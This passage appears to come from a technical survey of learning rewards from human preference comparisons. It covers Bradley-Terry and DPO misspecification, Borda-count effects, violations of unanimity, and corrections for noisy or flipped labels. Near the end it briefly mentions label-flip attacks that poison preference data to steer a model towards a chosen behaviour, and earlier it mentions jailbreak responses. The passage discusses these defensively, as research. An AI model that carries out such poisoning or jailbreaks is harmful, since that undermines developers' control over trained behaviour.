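The first term falls towards zero as the network grows, while the second depends only on the preferences. For the cycle, with both options in each comparison drawn at random from the three, the second term is 0.040 and the true excess is 0.038, so the bound is close.

A lower bound also keeps the excess loss above zero for a network of any size, if the true and predicted probabilities all stay some distance away from 0 and 1. But a fit with excess loss can still make the right decisions, as in the second example, where it orders every pair correctly. The paper shows that accuracy falls by at most the square root of twice the excess loss, but it gives no matching lower bound.

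No one has yet established a way to estimate triangle-curl from real preference data, and Wills and colleagues leave that to future work. An estimate would require comparisons for all three pairs in a triangle, which data sets with one comparison per prompt don't contain.

### Embedding loss and agreement cost

Reward models for language usually turn each response into a list of features, called an embedding, and compute a score from it. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, show that the excess loss of such a model is exactly the sum of two KL divergences:

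- The embedding loss is the divergence between the true probabilities and their averages over responses that the embedding can't tell apart.
- The agreement cost is the divergence between those averages and the model's predictions.

If the embedding can't distinguish A from C in the earlier cycle with probabilities of 2/3, it averages B's results against the two. B loses to A 2/3 of the time and to C 1/3 of the time, so its average loss rate is 1/2. Equal rewards match this average exactly, so the agreement cost is zero and the embedding loss is 0.057 per pair. If the embedding distinguishes all three options, it no longer averages out the cycle, so the embedding loss is zero and the agreement cost is 0.057.

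Dong and colleagues tested this on three human preference datasets. Jester contains ratings of jokes, which they converted into comparisons. Sushi contains rankings of types of sushi, and MT-Bench contains human judgments of conversations with chatbots. The researchers embedded the jokes, sushi names and chatbot responses with pretrained language encoders and varied the number of dimensions. As the dimension increased, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, both for explicit reward models and for DPO. The sum of the loss and the cost was often lowest at an intermediate dimension.

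The decomposition alone doesn't explain that last result. If a richer embedding keeps every distinction that a coarser one makes, every reward function available before is still available, so the best achievable loss can't increase. The total can rise only if something prevents the learner from finding or using the best reward, such as imperfect optimization or a limit on reward differences. The paper's lower bound assumes such a limit, which changes with the embedding. The experiments provide stronger evidence that disagreement becomes visible as embeddings improve than that developers should prefer coarser embeddings.

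The paper also examines whether training the embedding and the reward together would find the best balance. In its model, each round fits a reward and then shifts sampling towards responses with higher rewards. Neither source of error is guaranteed to shrink from one round to the next. The process can settle only when all the sampled responses have the same reward, since otherwise sampling would shift again. The analysis leaves out the penalty that some systems apply to departures from a fixed starting model, which counteracts this shift.

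### Pooled experts and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects the answers but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity when the answers come from many people, or the instructions the annotator was following. It proves that when there is hidden context, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by Borda count, the average probability that an option beats another one picked at random. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs and a reward model that can give each option any score.

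An option with a higher fitted reward also has more actual wins, because the fitted model's predicted wins for each option equal its actual wins. If A has a higher fitted reward than B, the model predicts that A beats each other option more often than B does, and that A beats B more than half the time. A therefore has more predicted wins than B, and so more actual wins.

The Borda count can overrule a majority. Suppose 60% of annotators rank A first, B second and C third, and 40% rank B first, C second and A third. Adding up each option's chances against the other two gives

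- A: 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2
- B: 0.4 + 1 = 1.4
- C: 0.4 + 0 = 0.4

so B gets the highest reward, although most annotators prefer A to both alternatives. The majority could fix this by lying. If they reported A, C, B instead, B's total would fall to 0.8 and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators may therefore have an incentive to misreport what they want.

Averaging each option's value over the population can give a different ranking from the Borda count, which largely ignores how much people care. The paper describes a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. Training on their comparisons teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. The majority benefits a little, but poorer students may not learn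 about aid that would have made college affordable.

As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues learn a distribution of scores for each option, so that a wide spread indicates hidden context. On data in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, the method detected the conflict without information about which annotators had which instructions. Penalising responses with a wide spread also made the reward model much less likely to favour responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. The penalty helps because many jailbreaks set helpfulness against harmlessness, but the spread doesn't indicate which goal should take priority.

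### The mix of alternatives

The Borda count also depends on which alternatives each option faces. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, extend the result to DPO and give an example with two equally common types of user:

| Response | Value to first type | Value to second type | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
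| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Response 2 has the highest average. If response 3 makes up 2% of the sampled responses and the other two are equally common, DPO also favours response 2 over response 1. If response 3's share rises to 4%, DPO favours response 1. This happens because response 1 wins 57% of its comparisons with response 3, while response 2 wins 52%, and responses 1 and 2 are so close in direct comparisons that a few more comparisons with response 3 change their order. Unlimited data wouldn't fix this, because the share of each response affects what the fit converges to.

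DPO can also favour an option that no type of user strongly prefers. In another of their examples, one type of user strongly prefers long summaries, a second strongly prefers short ones and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Short and long summaries have the highest average value, but medium ones have the highest Borda count. The margin is small, with a medium summary beating a short one only 50.3% of the time.

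In a more realistic example, Shirali and colleagues used a survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. They assumed a choice model and used it to estimate the reward of each answer for three political groups. "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward. "Not too likely" had the highest Borda count, although each group ranked it second or third. A moderate change in how often each answer appeared as an alternative changed the winner again.

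No method can reliably recover the average reward from anonymous comparisons, because a mild majority and an intense minority can produce the same pooled frequencies. Shirali and colleagues therefore propose pairing each comparison with a second one from the same annotator. This lets the learner estimate how much people's preferences vary and partly correct DPO. If every type of user judges every pair, a different training loss converges to the right policy, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. They prove that no loss that trains the policy directly can use the other pairs and still converge. Training a separate reward model for each type avoids the problem but takes more computing and storage.

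### Overruling a unanimous preference

When each option can take any score and every pair is compared equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit respects unanimity. If everyone prefers A to B, A has the higher Borda count and so gets the higher score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that this is no longer guaranteed when the reward must be a weighted sum of features.

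This example is modelled on a simplified construction in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026). Three dispatchers compare four courier runs. Two care only about speed, and the third cares only about smoothness.

| Run | Speed | Smoothness | Fitted reward, relative to P |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| P+ | 1.01 | 7.01 | −0.003 |
| Q | 4 | 3 | 0.55 |
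| R | 5 | 1 | 0.86 |

P+ is slightly better than P on both features, so all three dispatchers prefer it. But the best linear fit gives both features negative weights, about −0.07 for speed and −0.19 for smoothness, so it ranks P+ below P.

This happens because the fit has to match the size of the reward gaps as well as their order. On every other pair, two of the three dispatchers prefer the faster run, so the reward needs to rise by fairly similar amounts from P to Q and from Q to R. Speed rises by 3 and then by only 1, which is too uneven. Smoothness falls by 4 and then by 2, so a negative weight on smoothness matches the gaps better, and a small negative weight on speed evens them out further. P and P+ are so close together that ranking them in the wrong order adds almost nothing to the loss.

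Restricting the weights to nonnegative values, as in the original courier example, would prevent this failure. But that assumes nobody wants less of any feature, and other constructions involve people who do. The theorem of Ge and colleagues covers practically every convex loss researchers use to train rewards, including the Bradley-Terry loss and the hinge loss, which is the total shortfall described earlier. Rewards fitted with any of these losses can also contradict a set of majority preferences that some linear reward would fully satisfy.

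Training only on the majority's answer for each pair solves the second problem but not the first. Ge and colleagues prove that any method for linear rewards that looks only at majorities can overrule a unanimous preference. Their own method does the following:

1. Count how many other options each option beats by majority vote.
2. Require the final ranking to respect every unanimous preference.
3. Put first the option with the most majority wins, among those that some linear reward meeting this requirement can put first.
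4. Fill the second place in the same way, given the first, and continue down the list.

Each step needs only linear programming. A suitable ranking always exists if each person's ranking fits a linear reward, since any of those rankings respects all the unanimous preferences. That assumption is doubtful for real annotators. Annotators also rarely give complete rankings, so the learner would have to estimate from samples which preferences are unanimous.

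Hollender and Kraiczy proved that more flexible rewards can still overrule a unanimous preference under ordinary training. This holds for polynomials of any fixed degree and, if the parameters have a suitable limit, for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two. The counterexamples use more options as the rewards become more flexible. For polynomials of degree n, the proof uses n(n + 1) + 2 options, which is four for a linear reward and 112 for degree ten. This construction therefore doesn't apply to a model with far more flexibility than there are options to compare, though such a model may fit mistakes instead.

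The alternative is to change the data. In the courier example, the disputed pairs are hundreds of times further apart than P and P+, and they all lie in similar directions. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that linear rewards respect unanimity, under some further assumptions, if the differences between compared options all have the same length and point equally often in every direction. Even then, the rewards can contradict majority preferences. Real responses aren't spread this evenly, but developers could choose or reweight comparisons to get closer.

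Thousands of annotators are rarely unanimous. Hollender and Kraiczy consider unanimity more relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and a model compares responses under each one. A response could then receive a higher reward than another that is better on every principle.

### Rewards that a policy cannot express

DPO has another source of error, which remains even if a single expert follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. It treats the language model itself as a reward function. The implied reward of a response is

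β × ln(probability under the trained model / probability under the starting model),

where β controls how far training may move the model. A model with limited parameters can't adjust every probability independently, so it can express only some rewards. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO finds the closest of these to the true reward, again in KL divergence weighted by how often the data compare each pair.

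Their example has three responses with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The starting model picks each one equally often, and its single parameter raises the probability of the first response while lowering that of the second, or the reverse. The implied rewards are therefore close to α, −α and 0 for some number α. The result depends on the data:

- If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses, the fit sets α near 1 to match that pair. The model then favours the first response over the second, which is the best one. With β = 10, its average true reward falls from 1 to 0.97.
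- If the data compare all three pairs equally often, α is about −0.43, and the model correctly favours the second response.

The triangle-curl is zero here because the expert's probabilities come from true rewards. A model with more freedom to adjust its probabilities would solve the problem, but it would not do so for preferences with circular log-odds. Training an accurate reward model first and then optimizing the language model against it would also avoid the drop in reward, even with the same single parameter.

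Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable amount to the implied reward of each response in the training data. A penalty discourages adjustments that would change which policy is best. The adjustments resemble the slack that Nasipuri and colleagues gave to each option, but they make up for limits of the policy and are discarded after training.

On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge in many subjects, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters answered 25% of questions correctly before training. After training on a separate set of general preferences, it scored 27% with DPO and 39% with AuxDPO. When the training questions came from the test's own subjects, it scored 47% with DPO and 52% with AuxDPO. These results support AuxDPO but don't show why it did better, because its extra variables could also have absorbed mistakes in the preference labels.

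### Small errors in the model of the expert

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that a nearly correct noise model doesn't guarantee a nearly correct reward when the learner infers rewards from behaviour. They measure the distance between two reward functions, which ranges from 0, when both order all policies the same way, to 1, when the rewards are exact opposites after removing differences that don't affect the order of policies.

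The first result is that, for any model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward, including the Boltzmann model, an arbitrarily small change in the observed behaviour can lead to an error of nearly 1 in the inferred reward. An expert who is almost indifferent acts almost at random, whichever option they slightly prefer. If the model of the expert is slightly wrong, the learner may therefore infer the opposite preference.

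The second result is about the discount rate, which determines how much less a reward counts when it comes later. If the learner assumes a rate that differs at all from the expert's, the error can be at least 0.5, because some changes to a reward have no effect on behaviour at one discount rate but do affect it at another. The true reward may contain a very large change of this kind. The expert's behaviour doesn't reveal this change, but the change dominates the reward once the learner uses a different rate. Wrong assumptions about how actions affect the environment can cause errors of the same size.

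A wrong β, by contrast, is harmless in this setting because it only changes the scale of the inferred reward. A wrong β misled the courier's learner earlier, but that learner couldn't rescale its weights and had only one answer to learn from. With free weights and answers at many dial settings, it would have found the right ratio between the weights.

These are worst-case theorems about demonstrations, so they don't show how large the error would be for a typical expert who ranks options. The argument about discounting doesn't apply directly to comparisons based on the sum of rewards in a clip, since most of the hidden changes would affect those sums. It probably applies to the regret model of Knox and colleagues if people discount later rewards, because regret depends on the reward the robot could still get after the clip ends.

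Skalse and Abate suggest that a smaller hypothesis class could rule out the extreme rewards behind some of these results. A class limited to a few features with bounded weights excludes rewards with enormous hidden terms. But the restriction helps only if the class still contains the true reward, which is less likely when the class is smaller.

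## Measured effects of ranking noise, and training methods that allow for it

To measure how much harm ordinary ranking mistakes do, which worst-case theorems don't show, researchers add errors to rankings they know to be correct. They then check how much worse the learned reward or the resulting behaviour becomes.

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, ran an early test of ranking noise on T-REX, a method that learns from ranked demonstrations and is meant to outperform all of them. T-REX fits a neural network reward with the Bradley-Terry loss, then trains a policy on that reward. One task used nine poor runs of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. With the correct ranking, the trained robot travelled 15.1 units, compared with 3.7 for the best of the nine runs. The researchers then swapped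 random neighbours in the ranking and counted how many of the 36 pairs were in the wrong order. T-REX still performed fairly well until about 15% of the pairs, or roughly five, were wrong.

Swapping neighbours in a ranking is a mild kind of noise. A few swaps change the order only of runs of similar quality, and the result is still a ranking, so it contains no cycle.

In the second test, crowdworkers watched pairs of videos of Atari games, drawn from 12 runs per game, and picked the better performance. Six workers judged each pair. The researchers kept the majority answer and dropped pairs that ended in a tie or "not sure". The table compares the best run the learner saw with policies trained on the correct ranking and policies trained on the crowdworkers' answers.

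| Game | Accuracy of answers | Best run shown | Correct ranking | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 63% | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 88% | 32 | 221 | 253 |
| Enduro | 59% | 84 | 587 | 0.03 |
| Hero | 78% | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Pong | 80% | −6 | −2 | −13 |
| Q*bert | 76% | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 80% | 600 | 747 | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 85% | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 |

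The paper's text gives accuracy as ranging from 63% to 88%, which leaves out Enduro. With the crowdworkers' answers, T-REX beat the best run in five of the eight games, compared with seven when the ranking was correct. It failed at Hero with either ranking, so noise can explain only the failures in Enduro and Pong. Accuracy alone doesn't predict the outcome, since T-REX succeeded at Beam Rider with 63% and failed at Pong with 80%. Each score is the best of three training runs, which overstates the method's typical performance.

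### Why overlapping comparisons help

A Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by their number of wins under the conditions of the Borda result described earlier. Suppose each of 12 runs is compared once with every other, and each answer is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. The best run then wins 8.8 of its 11 comparisons on average instead of all 11, and the worst wins 2.2 instead of none. The worst run finishes with more wins than the best in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tries, although a direct comparison between them would be wrong 20% of the time.

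Overlapping comparisons help much less with neighbours in the ranking. Neighbours differ by only one deserved win, which the noise reduces to 0.6 on average, and the worse run gets more wins 28% of the time. The overlap therefore preserves the broad order of a list, but a learner that needs to separate two similar options should query that pair again.

None of this works if people tend to make the same errors. If crowdworkers overrate runs in which the player survives for a long time, a long, low-scoring run may win most of its comparisons, and collecting more answers only measures that bias more precisely. The Beam Rider data suggest that the six workers shared some mistakes. Their majority vote was 63% accurate. If their errors had been independent, each worker would have been right about 55% of the time, and they would have tied on about 20 of the 66 pairs. The researchers dropped only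 12.

T-REX also multiplies some ranking errors. For Hopper, it trained on 5,000 pairs of short excerpts, each labelled by the ranking of the full runs, so one pair of runs in the wrong order produced about 140 training pairs with the same mistake. Drawing more excerpts would not have corrected it.

Systematic errors can also come from software. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference data set. Correcting the scores changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples. Someone found the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the data set's release.

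### Simulated teachers

*B-Pref* compared two learning algorithms on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, using simulated teachers that each had one flaw. One teacher reversed 10% of its answers, and another followed the Boltzmann model with β = 1. Both algorithms often performed poorly with these two teachers. They did much better with a teacher that skipped pairs in which neither clip was any good, and with one that declared a tie when two clips were nearly equal. On the harder walking task, these two teachers even led to better results than one that always named the better clip. Letting the expert decline a question may therefore be better than forcing an answer.

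The benchmark also tested label smoothing, which lowers the learner's target probability for the preferred clip from 100% to 95%, but this made little difference.

### Preference noise in language models

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, ran a similar experiment on summarizing posts and answering requests. A reward model with 11 billion parameters stood in for the true reward. A smaller language model wrote eight responses to each prompt, which the researchers paired at random and labelled according to the large model, with errors of three kinds:

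- Random noise reverses every label with the same probability.
- Stochastic noise follows the Boltzmann model, so most errors are on close pairs.
- Gaussian noise adds a random amount to each response's reward before comparing the two.

They then trained the smaller model with DPO and measured how often its responses beat those from before this training, again according to the large reward model.

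When the error rate was below 30%, raising it by 10 percentage points lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. This makes sense because the learner depends on the margin by which correct labels outnumber wrong ones. Going from 10% errors to 20% reduces that margin from 80 points to 60, while going from 40% to 50% removes the remaining 20 points. Training still helped at 45% errors and did harm only when the labels were completely random. At equal error rates, the three kinds of noise did about the same damage.

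More recent tests have mostly confirmed these results. In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama 3.2 model and a Qwen 3 model on two data sets each, and used GPT-5 to judge the responses. Reversing 20% of the labels lowered plain DPO's win rate by 5.0 to 8.5 points, and reversing 40% lowered it by another 8.5 to 10.9. The second drop was larger in all four cases. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a smaller effect in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*. Reversing 40% of the labels lowered DPO's win rate by about 5 points on each of two data sets, using a Llama 3.2 model. Win rates stayed above 50% in both papers, but neither tested noise above 40%, where Gao and colleagues found the steepest losses. All these models have at most 8 billion parameters, so the results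 may not carry over to the largest current ones.

Wu studied reward models instead of policies. He trained two, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on 160,800 comparisons after reversing up to half of the labels. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy on test pairs by only 0.9 points, even though the model ordered 11% of the pairs differently from one trained on the original labels. Reversing 16% of the labels halved the smaller model's average reward gap between preferred and rejected responses. The larger model's gap halved at 33%.

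The Bradley-Terry model predicts much of the narrowing in the reward gap that Wu treats as a loss of signal, even when the learner still orders every pair correctly. If people prefer A to B 90% of the time and 16% of the labels are then reversed, A wins 77% of the time. The fitted reward gap falls from 2.2 to 1.2, but A still ranks first. The changed orderings are better evidence of harm, as is a further test in which each reward model picked the best of up to 64 responses. The model trained on 50% reversed labels picked no better than chance, but the scores it gave its chosen responses kept rising as the number of candidates grew.

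### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

If the learner knows that each label is wrong with probability e, it can cancel the average effect of the errors. Let L be the loss for the label in the data and L′ the loss if the label were the opposite. The corrected loss is

[(1 − e)L − eL′] / (1 − 2e).

To see why this works, let C be the loss on the correct label and W the loss on the wrong one. The label in the data is correct with probability 1 − e, and the corrected loss is then [(1 − e)C − eW] / (1 − 2e). With probability e it is wrong, and C and W change places. The average is

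[(1 − e)²C − e(1 − e)W + e(1 − e)W − e²C] / (1 − 2e).

The terms with W cancel, leaving C × [(1 − e)² − e²] / (1 − 2e). This equals C, because (1 − e)² − e² = 1 − 2e. On average, then, the learner minimizes the same loss as it would with correct labels.

For example, suppose the reward gap is 1.5 in favour of the correct option, so C is 0.20 and W is 1.70. With e = 0.2, the corrected loss is −0.30 for a correct label and 2.20 for a wrong one. The average is 0.8 × (−0.30) + 0.2 × 2.20 = 0.20, which equals C.

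The correction becomes unstable as e approaches one half because the division by 1 − 2e magnifies both terms:

| Flip rate e | Weight on the given label | Weight on the opposite label |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.13 | −0.13 |
| 20% | 1.33 | −0.33 |
| 40% | 3 | −2 |
| 45% | 5.5 | −4.5 |
| 49% | 25.5 | −24.5 |

Random variation grows in the same way. If a small sample throws A's observed win rate off by 2 points, the corrected rate is off by 2.5 points when e is 10%, 10 points at 40% and 100 points at 49%. An error in the estimate of e also distorts the corrected rate more when e is near one half.

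The corrected loss can also fall towards minus infinity when each pair has only one label, as is usual for language models. A flexible network can keep widening the reward gap on a pair, even a wrongly labelled one. The loss for the given label then approaches zero, while the subtracted loss grows without limit. The guarantee applies to averages over many labels, so on a fixed data set the learner has to stop training early or limit the reward gaps.

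The correction also shows why label smoothing helps so little. Smoothing uses (1 − e)L + eL′, which adds the opposite loss instead of subtracting it. If 20% of the labels are wrong and smoothing is also 20%, the average loss is the same as if 32% of the labels were wrong and there were no smoothing. Smoothing keeps reward gaps from growing too large, but it doesn't undo the errors. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, DPO with smoothing had a slightly lower average win rate than plain DPO for both models.

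Wang and colleagues correct the model's prediction instead of the loss. If the model gives the label in the data a probability of q, their loss is, up to a constant,

−ln[(1 − e)q + e(1 − q)].

With e = 0.05, the expression in brackets is 0.9q + 0.05, the formula Christiano and colleagues used in 2017 to allow for 10% random answers. This loss can't fall to minus infinity, and a pair whose label strongly contradicts the model's prediction has almost no influence on training.

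### Symmetric losses

Nishimori and colleagues avoid having to know the flip rate. Let z be the reward of the option labelled as preferred, minus the reward of the other. A loss ℓ is symmetric if

ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) = K

for some constant K, whatever z is. One example is the sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^z), for which K is 1. (Here e is the base of natural logarithms.)

Suppose a reward function has an average loss of R on correct labels. On a reversed label, a loss of ℓ(z) becomes K − ℓ(z). If a share f of the labels is reversed at random, the average loss is therefore

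(1 − f)R + f(K − R) = (1 − 2f)R + fK.

As long as f is below one half, the same reward function minimizes both this expression and R, because the noise only rescales the loss and adds a constant. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss lacks this property because ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) grows with the size of z, so reversed labels penalize large reward gaps.

The number of violated comparisons is also a symmetric loss, since a reward function without ties violates exactly one of a comparison and its reverse. The sigmoid loss is a smooth version of this count. Neither is convex, but the sigmoid loss is easier to reduce because it changes gradually with the weights.

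Nishimori and colleagues also allow different error rates for the two positions on the screen. Swapping the options only changes the sign of the reward difference, so the two rates combine into a single average rate if the same kinds of pairs appear in both orders. They prove that with unlimited data and a flexible enough reward function, symmetric losses recover the correct order of the options but not the sizes of the reward gaps.

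In a first test, the learner had to learn to prefer the larger digit in pairs of handwritten digit images. With 40% of the labels reversed, the Bradley-Terry loss ordered 58% of new pairs correctly, compared with 69% for the sigmoid loss. But symmetric losses do not always work well in practice. One that is convex and falls in a straight line as z rises ordered only 78% of new pairs correctly without added noise, compared with 90% for the Bradley-Terry loss.

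### Filtering and reweighting suspect labels

Another approach is to filter out pairs that are likely to be mislabeled. Gao and colleagues kept a pair only if its two rewards differed enough for the Bradley-Terry model to give one response at least a certain probability of winning. A threshold of 80% removed more than half of the data but consistently improved results under stochastic and Gaussian noise, which both produce most of their errors on close pairs. It didn't help against random noise, which is as common on easy pairs as on close ones. A threshold of 99% left too little data.

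These results are a best case for filtering, because the filter used the same large reward model that defined the correct labels. In practice, the filter would have to measure closeness with a model trained on the noisy labels.

Asking annotators to explain their choices may not expose wrong labels. Wu asked 50 people to pick the better of two responses and then justify their choice. On some trials, the justification page showed the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. Participants missed 91% of these swaps, and some explained why the rejected response was better.

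Distributionally robust training changes the weight of each pair instead of discarding any. It normally minimizes the loss on the worst mix of data within a set limit, which gives more weight to the pairs that the model fits badly. If those pairs have wrong labels, the extra weight increases their harmful effect on the model. Dr.DPO, a version of DPO designed for noisy preferences, therefore gives more weight to the pairs that the model fits well. In its simplest setting, a pair's weight is proportional to the probability that the model assigns to the observed label, so a label with a probability of 90% counts nine times as much as one with 10%.

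That setting minimizes the negative logarithm of the average predicted probability. Since the sigmoid loss is 1 minus the predicted probability, the same reward function minimizes both losses. This explains why Dr.DPO can tolerate random flips without knowing their rate.

### How the methods compare

The table shows win rates for Llama 3.2 models with 3 billion parameters when 40% of the labels are reversed. HH contains conversations with an assistant, TL;DR contains summaries, and rDPO is DPO with the flip-corrected loss.

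| Method | Nishimori and colleagues: HH | Nishimori and colleagues: UltraFeedback | Wang and colleagues: HH | Wang and colleagues: TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 79.6% | 55.5% | 69.8% | 56.1% |
| Label smoothing | 79.7% | 54.4% | 70.9% | 57.0% |
| rDPO | 79.7% | 55.2% | 84.4% | 77.3% |
| Sigmoid loss | 82.1% | 60.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Dr.DPO | not tested | not tested | 81.6% | 82.9% |
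| Corrected prediction | not tested | not tested | 85.6% | 77.2% |

Nishimori and colleagues found that rDPO did no better than plain DPO, while Wang and colleagues found that it raised the win rate by 15 to 21 points. One likely reason for the difference is the flip rate each team gave rDPO. Nishimori and colleagues used the rate at which they had reversed labels, but real data sets contain errors before anyone adds more. If 25% of the original labels were wrong, reversing a random 20% would bring the total to 35%, so a correction for 20% would be too weak. Wang and colleagues instead searched for the setting that worked best. The two teams also used different judges and training settings, and no test has isolated the cause.

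The evidence is stronger for the general approach than for any particular method. Losses that limit the influence of badly fitted pairs did better than plain DPO in both papers. But each paper's own method performed best overall, and Dr.DPO beat the corrected prediction on summaries with 40% of the pairs flipped.

### Which labels are wrong

In most of these tests, the researchers reversed labels at random, as the methods assume. If error rates differ between pairs, a sufficiently flexible reward can still get the order right under a symmetric loss, as long as every pair is labelled correctly more often than not. Pairs with more errors have less influence, so a less flexible reward may order them wrongly to fit others better.

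No adjustment to the loss can help when annotators usually mislabel a certain kind of pair. Nishimori and colleagues mention an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's responses to those of an older model, whatever their quality. That annotator's label is wrong whenever the older model's response is better, which violates the paper's assumption that error rates stay below one half.

Wu tested extreme noise by reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps and, separately, on the 30% with the largest. Reversing the close pairs nearly destroyed what both reward models had learned, while reversing the clear ones left most of it intact. In the smaller model, reversing close pairs changed the order of 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% for clear pairs. Wu concludes that errors on ambiguous pairs are especially harmful. This seems to contradict Gao and colleagues, who found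 that noise concentrated on close pairs did no more damage than random noise. But Wu reversed every close pair, whereas people who are unsure make errors in both directions, so his result mainly shows the harm from consistent errors about subtle differences.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) fits a model that uses features such as response length to predict how likely each label is to be wrong. When the chance of a flipped label depended on the example, plain DPO lost accuracy quickly, rDPO and label smoothing did moderately well, and the new method did best. The improvement depends on choosing features that explain the errors. If people really prefer shorter answers and the model counts that preference as error, the method will remove it.

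Deliberate attacks are even harder to correct for. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) distinguishes them from random noise and cites attacks that steer a model towards a chosen behaviour by reversing a small, carefully selected set of labels. The overall flip rate can then be tiny, so a correction based on it would have almost no effect.

### When apparent noise is disagreement

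All these methods assume that each pair has a correct label. If people sincerely disagree, the minority's answers look just like errors, and correcting for them can erase the minority's view.

If 70% of a group prefer response A, 30% prefer B, and nobody makes mistakes, the flip-corrected loss estimates the share who prefer A as (0.7 − e) / (1 − 2e), where e is the assumed flip rate. The estimate is 70% when e is 0, 75% when e is 10%, 83% when e is 20%, and 100% when e is 30%. An assumed flip rate equal to the size of the minority therefore gives an estimate that everyone prefers A. With β = 1 and a starting model that gives both responses equally often, the trained language model would give B 30% of the time without the correction and never with an assumed flip rate of 30%.

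Wang and colleagues' loss carries the same risk. They recommend setting the flip rate high enough to cover any plausible amount of noise and prove that overestimating the noise does no harm, but they assume that without noise everyone would prefer the same response. In this example, any assumed rate from 30% up to 50% would turn the 70% majority into certainty.

Symmetric losses can change which option comes first. In the earlier example, where 60% of annotators ranked A, B, C and 40% ranked B, C, A, the Bradley-Terry fit put B first. The sigmoid loss puts A first, because a majority prefers A to each alternative. The 40% who rank A last would be better off with the Bradley-Terry fit, even though it is less robust to noise.

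Published noise rates make it easy to mistake disagreement for error. Gao and colleagues report that 20% to 40% of preferences in language-model data are noisy, but they define noise as disagreement with a reference such as an expert's answer. Wang and colleagues repeat the figure and attribute the noise to ignorance, carelessness and social bias. Some of it is probably sincere disagreement. Wu cites research that found diverging preferences with systematic causes in more than 30% of examples, and his own participants agreed with the existing labels in the HH data only 56% of the time. Treating all of that disagreement as error would imply a flip rate of 44%, close to the point where the flip-corrected loss breaks down.

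Discarding suspect data has the same problem. Removing close pairs discards many of the pairs on which people are most likely to differ. Removing inconsistent annotators can also affect the results, as the changed verdicts in the study by Ghafouri and colleagues showed.

Defenders of correction can point out that some labels are wrong. An Atari run has a score, so a crowdworker who is asked which of two runs was better and picks the lower-scoring one has made a mistake. Correcting for such mistakes, or for the labels that researchers reversed in these experiments, doesn't override anyone's real preference.

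Wang and colleagues' method also beat plain DPO on data without added flips, winning 91% of comparisons on HH to DPO's 85%. They take this as evidence that the method removes errors already in the data. But GPT-5 was the only judge, so the results can't show whether the people in the minority were better or worse off.

Another reply is that uncorrected training doesn't protect minorities either. Raheja and Pochhi describe preference collapse, in which a model trained only to maximize its reward always gives the top-scoring response, however many people prefer another. In the example with two responses, that model would never give B, with or without a correction. The penalty for moving away from the starting model preserves some variety, so a developer who wants to serve the minority has to consider both the loss and the strength of that penalty.

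Asking people to judge the same pair twice can separate errors from disagreement. Suppose they give the same answer both times in 82% of cases. If their errors are independent, each answer is wrong 10% of the time, because 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If the group splits 70 to 30, correcting for those errors gives a true split of 75 to 25. The correction doesn't treat the minority view as an error, because it estimates the error rate only from how often people contradict themselves. Like majority votes on repeated questions, this method misses any mistake that someone makes both times.
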